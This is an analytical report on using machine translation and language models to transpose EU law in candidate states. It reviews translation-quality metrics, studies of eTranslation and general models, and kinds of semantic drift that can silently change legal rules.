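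Gold-plating, or adding requirements beyond those in a directive, is often deliberate and lawful, as when a parliament gives workers longer rest periods than the directive's minimum. It is a mistake when nobody decided on the addition. A drafter may forget to repeal an old national requirement, or may bring in an extra clause with text borrowed from another country's law. A language model could produce more of these mistakes, because it can add a plausible duty that appears in similar statutes but not in the directive. Reviewers would miss the extra duty if they checked only that every article of the directive has a national counterpart.

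To find such clauses, a reviewer has to start from the national draft and ask which provision of the EU act requires each obligation. A model could do a first pass of this too. But a tool that reports every excess as an error would list the longer rest period alongside the unnecessary form, and a ministry in a hurry might delete both.

### Does faster drafting produce better transposition?

The newer member states transposed directives faster than the older ones but were not correspondingly more accurate. The case for AI in accession work relies heavily on speed, and this record is the most direct evidence against the usual assumption that a state which drafts faster will transpose better. The evidence is limited because it compares different countries, not the same ministry working at two speeds. The researchers also dated each state's transposition by the first measure it reported, and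 they acknowledge that this measure may have little to do with the directive. A state could therefore look fast because it had reported a minor bylaw. The study does establish that early notification is a poor guide to correctness, which is a good reason not to judge an AI project by the number of acts a government adopts.

In the Single Market figures, nine of the 14 states that missed the 1% target for late transposition in December 2025 also had a high rate of incorrect transposition: Bulgaria, Germany, Spain, France, Italy, Hungary, the Netherlands, Austria and Poland. If overstretched ministries cause both problems, reducing their workload could reduce both. But the rate of incorrect transposition depends on which cases the Commission has opened, and Latvia and Luxembourg were late without an above-average rate.

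Drafting is also only part of the time a transposition takes. Suppose a ministry has two years and spends four months comparing texts and writing the law, while consultation, comments from other ministries, cabinet approval and parliament take up the rest. A tool that halves the drafting time would bring the law forward by two months, but the average overdue directive is almost ten months late. The saving would be larger in a candidate state with many acts to transpose and few drafters, but its parliament would then have to examine more laws in the same number of sittings.

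Saravakos (2026), in *Speed Over Substance*, makes a similar objection to the Commission's plans for faster lawmaking in Brussels. Saravakos, who works for one of the think tanks in the network behind the *EU Regulatory Quality Index*, argues that states are already limited by their capacity and willingness to implement rules, so producing rules more quickly could lengthen the backlog. The argument also applies to national drafting, where people who can check a law may be scarce. If a ministry with five experienced lawyers doubles its output of drafts, the lawyers have half as much time for each one. The Commission's own conformity checks already run late.

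A lawyer who no longer types out the table of concordance could improve the law by using the week saved to look for conflicts with other statutes, or to ask the enforcing authority whether it can enforce the rule. Candidate governments have a strong incentive to use the week for another draft instead, because the number of acts adopted is visible at once and their errors may not come to light until after accession. To find out which choice a ministry has made, somebody would have to score the provisions, as Zhelyazkova and colleagues did, in laws that the same ministry drafted with and without the tool, since counting adopted acts will not show it.

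## How accurate is machine translation of legislation?

Machine translation of statutes between the larger European languages is already good on average. In *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025), legally trained experts scored translations of Swiss federal laws, and the best general language model averaged about 95 out of 100. But no known figure shows how often a machine translation reverses or drops a legal rule. No known test covers legal translation for Albanian, Macedonian, Montenegrin, Serbian or Ukrainian, so candidate states that use these languages have to rely on results from other languages.

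### How to score a translation

The scores that are easiest to compute compare the machine's output with a reference, which is an existing professional translation. BLEU counts the short runs of words that the two texts share, ChrF does the same with runs of characters, and METEOR also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches. Translation edit rate (TER) is the number of words an editor would have to insert, delete, replace or move to turn the output into the reference, divided by the length of the reference, so a lower TER is better.

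These scores can favour the wrong translation. Suppose the reference reads "The authority may not disclose the information to third parties". A translation that leaves out "not" needs one edit in ten words, a TER of 0.10. A translation that reads "The authority may not reveal the information to any third party" needs three edits, a TER of 0.30, although it means the same thing as the reference.

Learned metrics are designed to measure meaning. Researchers train COMET, the most widely used, on human-rated translations to predict the rating a person would give. It takes the source, the output and the reference and returns one number, usually between 0 and 1, which some papers multiply by 100. A score of 0.96 does not mean that 96% of the sentences are correct. In *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) use COMET and the overlap scores only to compare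 systems because, they note, neither has a general threshold for acceptable legal translation.

The most informative way to measure accuracy is to have people count errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator marks each faulty passage, names the type of error and grades its severity. Each grade has a weight, and the score is the sum of the weights divided by the length of the text.

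Suppose a minor error carries a penalty of 1 point, a major error 5 and a critical error 25. One translation of a 10,000-word law has 40 minor errors, such as misplaced commas and clumsy word order, so its penalty is 40 points, or 4 per 1,000 words. Another has a single critical error, which turns "may not" into "may" and so gives an authority a power that the legislature had denied it. Its penalty is 25 points, or 2.5 per 1,000 words. The second translation scores better, although a court could safely apply only the first.

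Raising the weight of a critical error doesn't solve the problem, because enough comma errors will always outweigh it. Some evaluations have no critical grade. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, had translators grade errors only as major or minor. With weights of 5 and 1, the reversed prohibition would add only 0.5 penalty points per 1,000 words. Tests of translated legislation should therefore report critical errors separately.

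Even if translation rarely reverses the meaning of a rule, such errors add up over a text as long as the acquis, and they are hard to rule out by sampling. A lawyer who checks 200 randomly chosen provisions and finds no reversed rule can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.5% of all provisions contain one.

Because human error counts are expensive, researchers have tried to automate them. Thellmann and colleagues compared five automatic tools with professional translators on 225 exam-style items in nine languages. The best tool, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, marked 44% of the passages that the translators had marked as wrong, and the others marked between 8% and 32%. Some of the mismatch comes from disagreement about where an error begins and ends, and each language had only one human annotator. Even so, an automatic count of zero errors is weak evidence that a translation is free of them.

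### What the Commission's translators found in eTranslation

The European Commission launched its machine translation service, eTranslation, in November 2017. It trained the system on data from Euramis, the EU institutions' archive of professional translations, which now holds the equivalent of roughly 270 million pages. The service produced 890 million pages in 2025, according to the Commission, while the Commission's translation department translated about 2.5 million. The department's translators can have revised only a small fraction of the machine's output. The Commission tells users who need a perfectly accurate text to have a skilled professional revise it.

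The most detailed account of its performance on legislation, and one of the oldest, is Stefaniak (2020), *Evaluating the usefulness of neural machine translation for the Polish translators*, which reports on nine Commission translators who used the system for three months in 2018. Stefaniak analysed 48 of their texts, 22 of them legislative, and compared 3,178 raw machine-translated segments (usually sentences) with the final Polish.

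| Texts translated from English into Polish | Legislative | Non-legislative |
|---|---|---|
| Average edit rate (TER) | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Segments that needed no edits | 11.7% | 13.5% |

Legislation needed fewer corrections, probably because its phrasing is standard and repetitive. Still, the translators made about 34 edits for every 100 words. They used the machine only for sentences with no close match in their archive of earlier translations, so these were the harder sentences.

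The serious errors were easy to miss. A sentence on fishing fleets required states to respect capacity ceilings and also forbade them to exceed the ceilings by granting aid for new vessels. The Polish version left out the words "must be respected" but was still grammatical, so it lost the general duty and kept only the rule on aid. In another sentence the system used two different Polish words for "stocks". It also often invented translations of the titles of EU acts, which translators must quote exactly as published in the Official Journal.

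In a small timing test with six translators and 12 sentences, the translators averaged 0.32 words a second when editing machine output and 0.22 when translating from scratch. But the sentence that needed the fewest corrections took longer to edit than to translate. It cited an article of an older regulation, and the translator had to look up that article in both languages to check the Polish. Laws contain many such references, so editing may save less time than a good edit rate suggests. Stefaniak concluded that the productivity gain was modest and the risk to quality substantial.

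Slovene translators at the Commission reported similar problems. Arnejšek and Unk (2020), in *Multidimensional assessment of the eTranslation output for English–Slovene*, collected examples in which the system dropped the word "not" or turned "requirements on SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises) into "requirements of SMEs". It also invented Slovene words, including one for "becoming" in "becoming a Maltese citizen". Their list contains only errors that colleagues noticed and chose to report, so it doesn't show how often the system makes them. All 43 translators who answered a survey in late 2018 still preferred eTranslation to the Commission's previous system, although the previous system's mistakes were easier to spot.

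Lesznyák's *Hungarian translators' perceptions of neural machine translation in the European Commission* found that views on the usefulness of machine translation differed widely. *Quantifying the Effect of Machine Translation* (Macken, Prou and Tezcan, 2020) collected data from 20 professionals translating into French and Finnish, but it studied the effect on the translation workflow rather than the legal accuracy of the text.

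All the evidence above describes an older system. The Commission says that an AI upgrade in 2025 brought "dramatic improvements in translation quality", but it gives no figures. In a small recent check, Moran and colleagues used eTranslation to translate privacy policies, and a lawyer reviewed five of them in French, German and Croatian. The critical errors were mostly passages that the system had left untranslated, and the researchers fixed them. The lawyer graded inconsistent modal verbs as medium errors, which may be fair for a privacy policy but would be too lenient for a statute.

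### General language models and dedicated translation systems

Early tests of chatbots on legal texts were very small. *Large Language Models "Ad Referendum"* (Briva-Iglesias, Cavalheiro Camargo and Dogru, 2024) tested GPT-4, Google Translate and the open model Vicuna on one 537-word English contract, translated into Spanish, Catalan, Brazilian Portuguese and Turkish. The contract was divided into 30 segments, and one professional translator per language judged the translations.

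Google Translate did better than GPT-4 in 15 of the 16 automatic comparisons, but the translators ranked GPT-4 slightly higher in every language except Turkish. GPT-4 also used terms more consistently. In Turkish, it translated "trust loan" the same way all four times, while Google Translate used three different terms. Neither system was reliable enough to use unchecked. Even in Spanish, the best language for both, each kept the full meaning in only 25 of the 30 segments.

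Niklaus and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, assembling more than 180,000 matching passages from Swiss federal laws, official summaries of leading Supreme Court decisions and court press releases. Switzerland is a useful comparison for the EU because its laws must mean the same thing in German, French and Italian. The experts, all co-authors with at least a bachelor's degree in Swiss law, scored a sample of translations from four systems for accuracy and completeness. The table also gives scores from GEMBA-MQM, an automatic method in which a language model looks for MQM errors.

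| System | Experts, laws | Experts, court summaries | GEMBA-MQM, laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general model) | 94.6 | 89.2 | 88.9 |
| o1 (general model that reasons at length before answering) | 89.9 | 84.3 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (open model, further trained on Swiss legal texts) | 85.7 | 84.9 | 81.8 |
| MADLAD-400-7B (dedicated translation system) | 83.8 | 71.8 | 88.6 |

Every system did better on laws than on court summaries, and the dedicated one scored 12 points lower on the summaries. This agrees with Stefaniak's finding that legislation is relatively easy to translate. A general model now looks like the better choice for both kinds of text, at least in these languages.

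The automatic metric GEMBA-MQM put MADLAD almost level with Claude on laws, while the experts put it 11 points behind. The researchers then built their own automatic judge, which matched the experts better than any other metric they tried. It ranked MADLAD first across all the test laws, although the differences between the leading systems were small.

An average of 95 is also compatible with very different risks, since 20 translations could each have a small flaw, or 19 could be perfect and one worthless. Two of the experts scored each translation. Their scores were identical in almost half the cases but at least 30 points apart in 8%, so a ministry that relies on one reviewer may get a quite different verdict than it would from a second.

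Another Swiss team, An, Jungo and colleagues (2026), found in *Reasoning Before Translation* that automatic scores can be nearly useless for choosing between good systems. They tested six commercial models on 18,100 sentence pairs from Swiss statutes, and the COMET scores ranged only from 84.2 to 85.9. OpenAI's o3, which cost $8 per million tokens of output, came first, but Mistral Small scored 84.4 and cost $0.15. A ministry going by these scores would have good reason to buy the cheaper model.

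A legal expert then scored 240 of the translations from 1 to 10. The correlation between these scores and COMET was 0.24, so COMET accounted for about 6% of the variation in the scores. ChrF, with a correlation of 0.05, accounted for almost none. These correlations may understate how well the metrics work, because one person's scores are noisy and correlations shrink when nearly all the translations are good. Niklaus and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 for XCOMET, a later relative of COMET, after removing translations on which their experts strongly disagreed. That is still too low for a ministry to accept or reject the translation of a particular law based on its score.

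An and colleagues also improved small open models, which a ministry could run on its own computers. The best of these scored close to the weakest commercial models on COMET. But the training rewarded translations for scoring high on ChrF, and it is unclear whether a lawyer would notice the improvement.

### What a glossary and several rounds of checking add

Hong Kong has to translate its court judgments between English and Chinese, and it has an official glossary of legal terms. *TransLaw* (Xuan and Kit, 2026) used the glossary and judgments from the city's highest court to test 13 models. Its system, also called TransLaw, divides the work among several copies of a model. One looks up legal terms in the glossary, another translates, and others check the meaning, terminology, citations and style and send back corrections.

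With GPT-4o, this raised the XCOMET score from 69 to 85. When the researchers tested three other models and removed parts of the system one at a time, removing the glossary lowered each model's score by about 4.7 points. Models trained on legal texts did not always beat general ones, so a good glossary may be a better investment than a specialised legal model.

Ten certified legal translators then compared 200 passages of the output with the official translation of one judgment. They rated TransLaw higher for legal accuracy and the official version higher for coherence and style. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single judgment and a pair of languages with an enormous amount of training text. Hong Kong's legal translators had also spent decades settling the city's bilingual legal vocabulary before the test.

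The researchers estimate that a professional translation of the 11,585-word judgment would cost about $1,390, while TransLaw would cost $0.35 plus about $463 for a human editor. Almost all of the TransLaw cost is for human checking, so a ministry that wants to save more has to check less. The editing estimate may be too low for legislation, given how long Stefaniak's translators needed to verify a sentence with one cross-reference.

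### Were the test texts in the training data?

Moran and colleagues made the most direct recent comparison on EU law. They had eTranslation and GPT-4o translate 77 data protection documents from English into 21 other EU languages. The documents came from JRC-Acquis, a public collection of EU legal texts in many languages. eTranslation's COMET scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.96 across languages, and GPT-4o's ranged from 0.49 to 0.81. The gap was largest for languages with less training text, such as Greek and Maltese. The two systems did about equally well on general texts from outside EU law.

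This could mean that eTranslation has learned the vocabulary of EU law, which would make it the obvious choice for translating legislation. But it may also have trained on some of the test documents, in which case it would be partly repeating official translations it had already processed. The researchers acknowledge this problem and do not know how many of the documents were in the training data. Even if none were, a system trained on the EU's archive is likely to choose the EU's standard phrases, which would raise its scores on the overlap metrics because the reference translations use the same phrases.

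The Swiss and Hong Kong tests both use official translations that anyone can find online, so the models may have seen them in training. Niklaus and colleagues kept their test laws out of their own models' training data and favoured recent laws, but they could not control what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had trained on. All these scores may therefore be somewhat higher than the models would get on unseen text.

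This uncertainty is a particular problem for candidate states. A system translating a regulation into Greek can draw on decades of EU law in Greek, but a state that brings in a new official language has no complete archive of this kind. eTranslation's high scores on EU law are therefore the ones least likely to carry over to such a language.

Candidate states could, however, run cleaner tests than the researchers did. No commercial model should have had access to a translation that lawyers have revised but the government has not yet published. A ministry could have several systems translate the same act and count the critical errors in each version. It would need to keep the revised translation private until the test was over.

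### How far do the results carry over to candidate states' languages?

Moldova is in the best position because its official language is Romanian, in which the complete acquis already exists. For the other languages, the first question is whether European tools cover them. A University of Kassel guide to eTranslation lists all the official EU languages and eight others, including Ukrainian. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) presents an open language model for the 24 official languages and 11 others, which include Ukrainian but no other language in this group.

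| Language | Close relative among the EU's official languages | eTranslation | EuroLLM-22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | Polish, less closely related than the pairs below | Yes | Yes |
| Montenegrin | Croatian | Not on the Kassel list | No |
| Serbian | Croatian | Not on the Kassel list | No |
| Macedonian | Bulgarian | Not on the Kassel list | No |
| Albanian | None | Sources conflict | No |
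| Georgian | None | Sources conflict | No |

EU websites conflict on whether eTranslation covers Albanian and Georgian. The European Labour Authority's site says both are available. The European Commission's education site uses eTranslation but excludes both, along with Serbian, Macedonian and Bosnian. It also excludes Arabic, which the Kassel list includes, so its exclusions may reflect a choice by that site. Even if eTranslation covers a language, that does not show how good its translations are.

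The Commission released its own language model on 16 July 2026, built on a model from the French company Mistral and trained on Euramis. Slator (2026) reported that it covers the 24 official languages and that only organisations based in the EU may use it. That excludes ministries in Tirana or Kyiv, although an EU-based contractor could presumably use it.

Montenegrin and Serbian have the best prospects of the languages without an official acquis. Both are extremely similar to Croatian, as The Brussels Times' *How the EU translates* notes, and the EU's archive contains its whole body of law in Croatian. In the test by Briva-Iglesias and colleagues, GPT-4 did much better in Catalan than in Turkish, even though Catalan has less parallel text with English. The researchers suggest that Catalan's similarity to Spanish and Portuguese may have helped. A model could draw on Croatian in the same way,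 though it may also carry over Croatian institutions and terms. JRC-Acquis has no Croatian texts, so the comparison of eTranslation and GPT-4o doesn't cover Croatian.

Bulgarian could play a similar role for Macedonian. Ukrainian has more text than the others in this group, but far less than one would expect from its number of speakers. According to *UA-Legal-Bench* (2026), Ukrainian makes up 0.5% of mC4, a large collection of web pages used to train language models, and Polish has 2.4 times as much. The paper introduces the first test of legal reasoning in Ukrainian, with 2,000 court decisions, but does not test translation.

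Results for German, French or Italian are least informative about Albanian and Georgian, which have no close relatives that could make up for a shortage of their own texts. Turkish, Maltese and Romansh are probably better guides. In Turkish, GPT-4 kept the full meaning of only 16 of the 30 contract segments. For Romansh, which fewer than 50,000 people speak in Switzerland, Niklaus and colleagues found that the best general models translated well into other languages, but that every model did worse, sometimes much worse, when translating into Romansh.

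If Albanian behaves the same way, the same model could translate an Albanian statute well into English for the Commission and an EU regulation poorly into Albanian for the country's judges. Officials in Brussels would be badly placed to notice the problem, because they would be reading the English translations. The gap should be smaller for Albanian than for Romansh, because Albanian has millions of speakers and much more text. The newest models are also stronger than the ones in these tests, but knowing how much of the gap remains would require testing them on Albanian.

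In new languages, many EU concepts also have no established national term, so an accuracy score cannot show whether the machine chose a good one. Somssich (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Capable of Validating Language Policy Choices*, points out that when a translator edits machine output, the software has already made the first choice of term. Drafters can often replace a poor term when they transpose a directive, but not in a regulation, and Somssich warns that a bad name for a new EU concept may be impossible to correct later.

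Before it joined the EU, Croatia adopted a terminology policy that recommended terms of Latin, Greek or other foreign origin because they were more likely to mean the same thing across languages. If a state settles its terms before translating, it can give the list to the translation system, as Xuan and Kit did with the Hong Kong glossary. Otherwise, its new laws may use three names for the same thing, as with "trust loan" in Turkish.

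## How can a fluent text change the law without anyone noticing?

When the meaning of a rule drifts, the text still reads fluently and average accuracy scores hide the change, so reviewers need to know which parts of a rule are most likely to change.

### Eight kinds of semantic drift

The table gives an invented example of each kind.

| What changes | Source | After the drift | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
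| Duty or permission | The authority shall publish its decision | The authority may publish its decision | The public can no longer insist on seeing it |
| Negation | Operators may not transfer the permit | Operators may transfer the permit | A ban becomes a permission |
| Reach of a condition or exception | Farms, and shops with fewer than ten staff, need no licence | Farms and shops with fewer than ten staff need no licence | Large farms may now need one |
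| "And" or "or" | Applicants must show training or experience | Applicants must show training and experience | People who have only one of the two lose access |
| Defined term | "Waste holder" throughout the act | "Waste owner" in one article | A haulier who holds waste without owning it escapes the duty |
| Number or deadline | Within 30 days of receiving the decision | Within 30 days of the decision | The applicant loses the days the letter spends in the post |
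| Cross-reference | Exempt under Article 9(3) | Exempt under Article 9(4) | A different group gets the exemption |
| Term from the wrong legal system | "Worker", in the sense EU law gives it | The national term for someone with an employment contract | People without a standard contract lose protection |

Almost all these kinds of error have been documented in EU legislation, where people made them without help from a language model. The EU's 2006 border code allows authorities to presume that foreigners without an entry stamp in their passports have overstayed. Authorities "may" expel those who cannot disprove this, but the Spanish version alone says they "shall". The provision repeated an earlier convention whose Spanish text was correct, so the error arose when the wording should simply have been copied.

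The Spanish version of an EU border rule required expulsion, while the other language versions only allowed it. The difference mattered when two Bolivians challenged their expulsion from Spain and a court in Murcia asked whether EU law allowed a fine instead. The Commission pointed out the discrepancy, and the European Court of Justice confirmed in its *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 October 2009* that expulsion was optional.

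Some changes weaken a legal commitment without clearly breaking the law. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tests whether models can find discrepancies planted in contracts. In one example, the original clause says employees "shall receive" overtime pay at one and a half times the normal rate. The altered clause says they "may receive" whatever management decides, which breaks US federal law. Changing a promise to comply with employment law into a promise of "reasonable efforts" also weakens the commitment, but the test's guidance doesn't count it as clear non-compliance. A reviewer who looks only for outright contradictions would not flag it.

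Negation can cause errors even when a translation keeps the word "not", which eTranslation sometimes dropped. A rule that an authority "may not disclose names and addresses" could ban disclosing either one, or only disclosing both together. *Coordination, ambiguity and divergence in legal acts of the European Union* (Mattissen, 2019) explains that the meaning depends on whether the reader applies "not" or "and" first. A translator who writes "neither names nor addresses" chooses the first reading, although the source allows both.

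Similar choices determine whom or what a condition covers. Mattissen gives the example of an applicant who must be an EU citizen or a resident of a member state and be in employment. An unemployed EU citizen qualifies only if the employment condition applies to residents alone. *The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law* (Van der Jeught, 2025) describes a real case in which a German wine producer, Hans Röser, had enriched young wine with concentrate from Italian grapes. The ban in the German text could be read as covering only the finished table wine, and the first court acquitted him. The English, French and Italian versions did not allow that reading.

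A mismatch between "and" and "or" in different language versions can change how much a rule demands. In the European Parliament's first-reading text of the EU's data protection regulation, the English and French versions required companies to take appropriate "technical or organisational measures", while the German version required both kinds. The EU's copyright directive counts the facilities of certain outside contractors as a broadcaster's own. Most versions require the contractor to act on the broadcaster's behalf and under its responsibility, but the German version requires only one of the two.

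The best evidence on defined terms comes from corrigenda, the formal corrections that the EU publishes when it finds errors in its legislation. *Corrigenda of EU Legislative Acts as an Indicator of Quality Assurance Failures* (Biel and Pytel, 2021) studies corrections to the Polish versions. A regulation on cattle and beef defined "holding" and "keeper", but the Polish text used two words for each. The two words for "holding" meant "farm" and "breeding farm", so a Polish farmer who fattened cattle but did not breed them could reasonably wonder which articles applied.

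One badly chosen word can do harm even if the translator uses it consistently. A directive on calves restricted tethering, but the Dutch version referred to chains. Dirk Endendijk, a farmer, was guilty of an offence even though he had used rope. Van der Jeught notes that the Dutch text kept the error until 2015, seven years after the Court's ruling.

Biel and Pytel also list errors in dates and references. The EU's insolvency regulation originally applied to proceedings opened "after" 26 June 2017. A correction changed this to "from" that date, which moved proceedings opened on the day itself from the old regime to the new one. Another regulation cited Regulation 1095/2010, which set up the EU's securities authority, instead of 1093/2010, which set up its banking authority, and nobody could detect that error from the sentence alone.

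Terms can also come from the wrong legal system. The Polish version of the rules on aviation security translated "unauthorised interference" as "unlawful interference", a term that covers only intentional acts, although the rule also covers accidental ones. A translator made the opposite error by rendering "judicial arrangements" literally when the Polish code of civil procedure already had a term for them. Somssich warns that words such as "company", "contract" and "warranty" exist in both EU and national law but may differ in meaning. A model that picks the usual national word will often be right, but its output will not show when it is wrong.

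Nearly two-fifths of the 82 corrigenda to Polish versions of major regulations in 2015–2017 corrected only errors that were already in the English text. Checking the translation against the English would not have caught these. Most of the rest corrected errors in translations that should have had the EU's strictest checks, including a full bilingual revision. Translations made by a candidate state can be much worse. Soon after joining in 2004, Poland sent the EU institutions more than 4,500 pages of corrections to translations it had produced under time pressure.

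### Common phrases crowd out exact ones

Language models can drift from exact legal wording because they favour probable continuations, and that wording is often improbable. "Products which cause harm" is a more ordinary phrase than "products which may cause harm", but a ban on the first covers fewer products, because the authority has to prove the harm. Including the source text in the prompt makes the exact wording much more probable, which is usually enough to preserve it. When it isn't, the error tends towards the more familiar phrase, which a tired reader also expects to see.

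Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured this tendency outside law. Five models paraphrased sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model judged whether each paraphrase expressed more or less certainty than the original. The level of certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. When the researchers set the models to always choose the most probable next token, the distortion grew, mainly because the models expressed even more certainty. Instructions to preserve the original certainty helped but did not solve the problem.

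These rates are probably not the rates for legislation. In the study, "may" expresses possibility, while in most statutes it gives permission, and a model might be more careful with a text it recognises as law. The human judges who checked the automatic scores also agreed only weakly with one another. But the finding applies directly to rules about risk, which are common in EU law on chemicals, food and medicines.

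The evidence on the vocabulary of duty is more reassuring. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compared millions of words written by people and by models. The models used "must" and "cannot" at least as often as people did, probably because they had learned from formal prose, but they used "should" and "have to" less. The study covers free writing, so it does not show whether a model keeps a modal verb that is already in a source. The shortage of "should" could still matter in the recitals that open an EU act, which explain its purpose and create no duties of their own. Recitals typically use "should", and a model that replaced it with "must" would make an explanation look like an obligation.

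Negated duties look riskier. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) asked models whether sentences expressed an obligation. GPT-4o found one in 6% of a set of sentences without obligation words, in 99% once such words were added, and in 89% when those words were negated. Finding an obligation is correct for "must not", which is a prohibition, but wrong for "does not have to", so the 89% is not simply an error rate. It does suggest that GPT-4o, now an old model, reacted more to the keyword than to its meaning in the sentence. This matters for statutes because "is not obliged to notify" differs from "is obliged to notify" by only one word.

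### Long acts in small pieces, and everything through English

Software often splits a long act into pieces before a model translates it. Suppose Article 2 defines "holding" and Article 31 imposes a duty on every holding. If the two articles are in different pieces, the model translates Article 31 without access to its translation of Article 2, and may use a different, equally good word for "holding". Each article reads well on its own, but a lawyer who reads them together will assume the two words have different meanings.

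The same can happen to human translators who divide up a text or work in a hurry. The Polish version of a 2013 regulation on agricultural markets used four equivalents for "vine plantings". The regulation was part of a batch, totalling more than 600 pages, that appeared in the Official Journal on a single day. Biel and Pytel add that the consistency checks built into translation software work poorly in languages whose words change their endings. Ukrainian, Serbian and Albanian are all such languages.

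A reviewer needs to check whether a term stays consistent, rather than whether it matches the source. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of simplified legal sentences, accepts "vehicle" for "automobile" if the simplified text uses it every time, but counts an error if the text alternates between the two. Most of the study's annotators were reluctant to declare any pair of sentences legally equivalent, so the researchers had to soften the scale. Newer models can process a whole act without splitting it, and a glossary fixes the main terms in advance, but phrases missing from the glossary can still vary.

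Working from English alone also loses information. English is usually the source for the other language versions, although all of them are equally authentic in law. The advertising directive mentions "misleading and unlawful comparative advertising", which in English could mean one kind of advertising with both faults or two separate kinds. The French version repeats the word for advertising, showing that there are two. A dispute over the phrase reached the Court of Justice, which held that they were separate infringements, as IPPT's *Misleading advertising and unlawful comparative advertising are two independent infringements* records. A model translating the English into Albanian or Macedonian would have to choose one reading, and would probably not flag the ambiguity.

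The loss also occurs in translation into English. Polish has several words for "or", and lawyers generally use *lub* where both options may apply and *albo* where only one may. English normally uses "or" for both. A statute translated into English for the Commission, or through English into a third language, can lose the distinction even if every word of the translation is defensible.

Translation systems also have trouble with legal terms in smaller languages. *Towards English* (2026) tested a system translating from English into Mizo, a language of north-eastern India, on 230 passages containing legal terms. In 21.7% of them the system kept an English word that the human translator had replaced, and in 8.3% it used a native word where the translator had kept the English one, as with "affidavit". The candidate states' languages have far more written text than Mizo, so their rates should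 be lower. Leftover English is easier to spot than a native word with the wrong legal meaning.

### A constructed example: the 48-hour week

Errors also build up when each drafting step starts from the output of the previous one. Suppose each step preserves any given qualifying word with probability *p*, and no later step restores a lost word. The word then survives *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 0.97, an act with 300 qualifying words loses about 9 of them in one step, and about 34 over the four steps of translating, summarising, comparing and redrafting.

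Article 6(b) of the EU's Working Time Directive limits the average working week to 48 hours, including overtime. A separate article sets the period for calculating the average, which is normally up to four months. The following chain of errors is hypothetical, and no ministry is known to have made it.

A model first translates the rule correctly. A second prompt asks for a summary of the directive's main duties, and the model writes: "Working time, including overtime, may not exceed 48 hours a week." The summary omits the word "average", perhaps because the article that explains it was in another piece of the text. A third prompt asks for a national provision based on the summary. The national labour code already has a chapter on overtime, which allows eight hours a week on top of ordinary working time, and the model produces a sentence that fits that chapter: "Working time may not exceed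 48 hours a week."

| Text | Farm: eight weeks of 60 hours, then eight of 36 | Factory: 56 hours every week, eight of them overtime |
|---|---|---|
| Directive and translation | Lawful, because the average is 48 | Unlawful, because the average is 56 |
| Summary, without "average" | Unlawful in the 60-hour weeks | Unlawful |
| Draft law, without "including overtime" as well | Unlawful in the 60-hour weeks | Lawful |

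When the word "average" disappears, the farmer loses the long harvest weeks that the directive allows and has to hire more people or leave crops in the field. Workers are protected from 60-hour weeks, but those who wanted extra hours in summer and shorter weeks in winter lose that option. The directive lets states set stricter limits, so the state has not breached it, but it has made the rule stricter than the directive requires ("gold-plating") without anyone deciding to.

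Without the words "overtime included", the factory owner can have each worker at work for 128 more hours over 16 weeks than the directive permits, which puts the state in breach. The farmer gets nothing back, because the limit is 56 hours even with eight hours of overtime. The final law is therefore stricter than the directive for the farmer and weaker for the factory owner, and a reviewer who checks only whether it protects workers enough will miss the extra restriction on the farmer.

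Both texts still contain "48 hours a week", and a table of concordance would pair them. A lawyer who compared the draft with the summary would find only the missing overtime, and would have to check the directive to find both errors. The damage would also have been smaller if the third prompt had included the directive instead of the summary, because the drafting step could then have kept the word that the summary left out.

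### How much survives repeated rewriting

The largest experiment on chains of this kind, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields. These included accounting ledgers, recipes and computer code, but not legislation. A model made a complicated change, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense, and then had to undo it. A perfect model would return the original, so the researchers could measure the damage without needing a human-written answer to compare against. They repeated the change and its reversal ten times, for 20 steps in all.

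| Model | Score after 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 93.5 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 90.1 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 71.5 |

These were the three best models, and newer ones have since overtaken them. The formula *p*ⁿ fits the short chains fairly well. If Gemini had kept losing content at the rate of its first two steps, it would have scored 93.7 after four steps and about 72 after 20. Its actual score after 20 was higher, so the formula seems to overstate the loss in long chains. A ministry's chain is more likely to have four steps than 20.

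Splitting and merging files is also harder than translating an article, so the scores cannot serve as estimates for legislation. The pattern of the errors is more worrying than their number. Laban and colleagues found that the models made a few severe errors rather than many small ones, and did worse with longer documents. A reviewer who has read thirty clean pages will find it hard to catch an error on the thirty-first. General-purpose similarity measures, including a model acting as judge, explained at most a quarter of the variation in the researchers' own field-specific scores.

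Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase the same text repeatedly. In the medical sentences, Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. If each paraphrase had raised the certainty in 20% of the remaining cases, the figure after five would have been 67%. In the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. A few paraphrases may therefore do much of the damage that many would.

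*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that small changes also accumulate when models translate a text back and forth between languages, and that tighter prompts and a lower temperature reduce them. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Belem and colleagues found that removing chance altogether made certainty distortion worse, which seems to conflict with this result. Both can be true if a low temperature prevents random departures from the source but makes the model more likely to choose familiar phrases. If so, a ministry that sets the temperature to zero will get more consistent drafts, but some of the same errors will recur across them.

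No known experiment has taken an EU act through translation, summary, comparison and drafting, then counted the duties, exceptions and defined terms that remained. Van der Jeught expects AI both to catch and to introduce mismatches between language versions. It could have flagged the Dutch "chain" before the directive became law, but it could also produce versions that only seem to match, and people could then take much longer than planned to find the differences.

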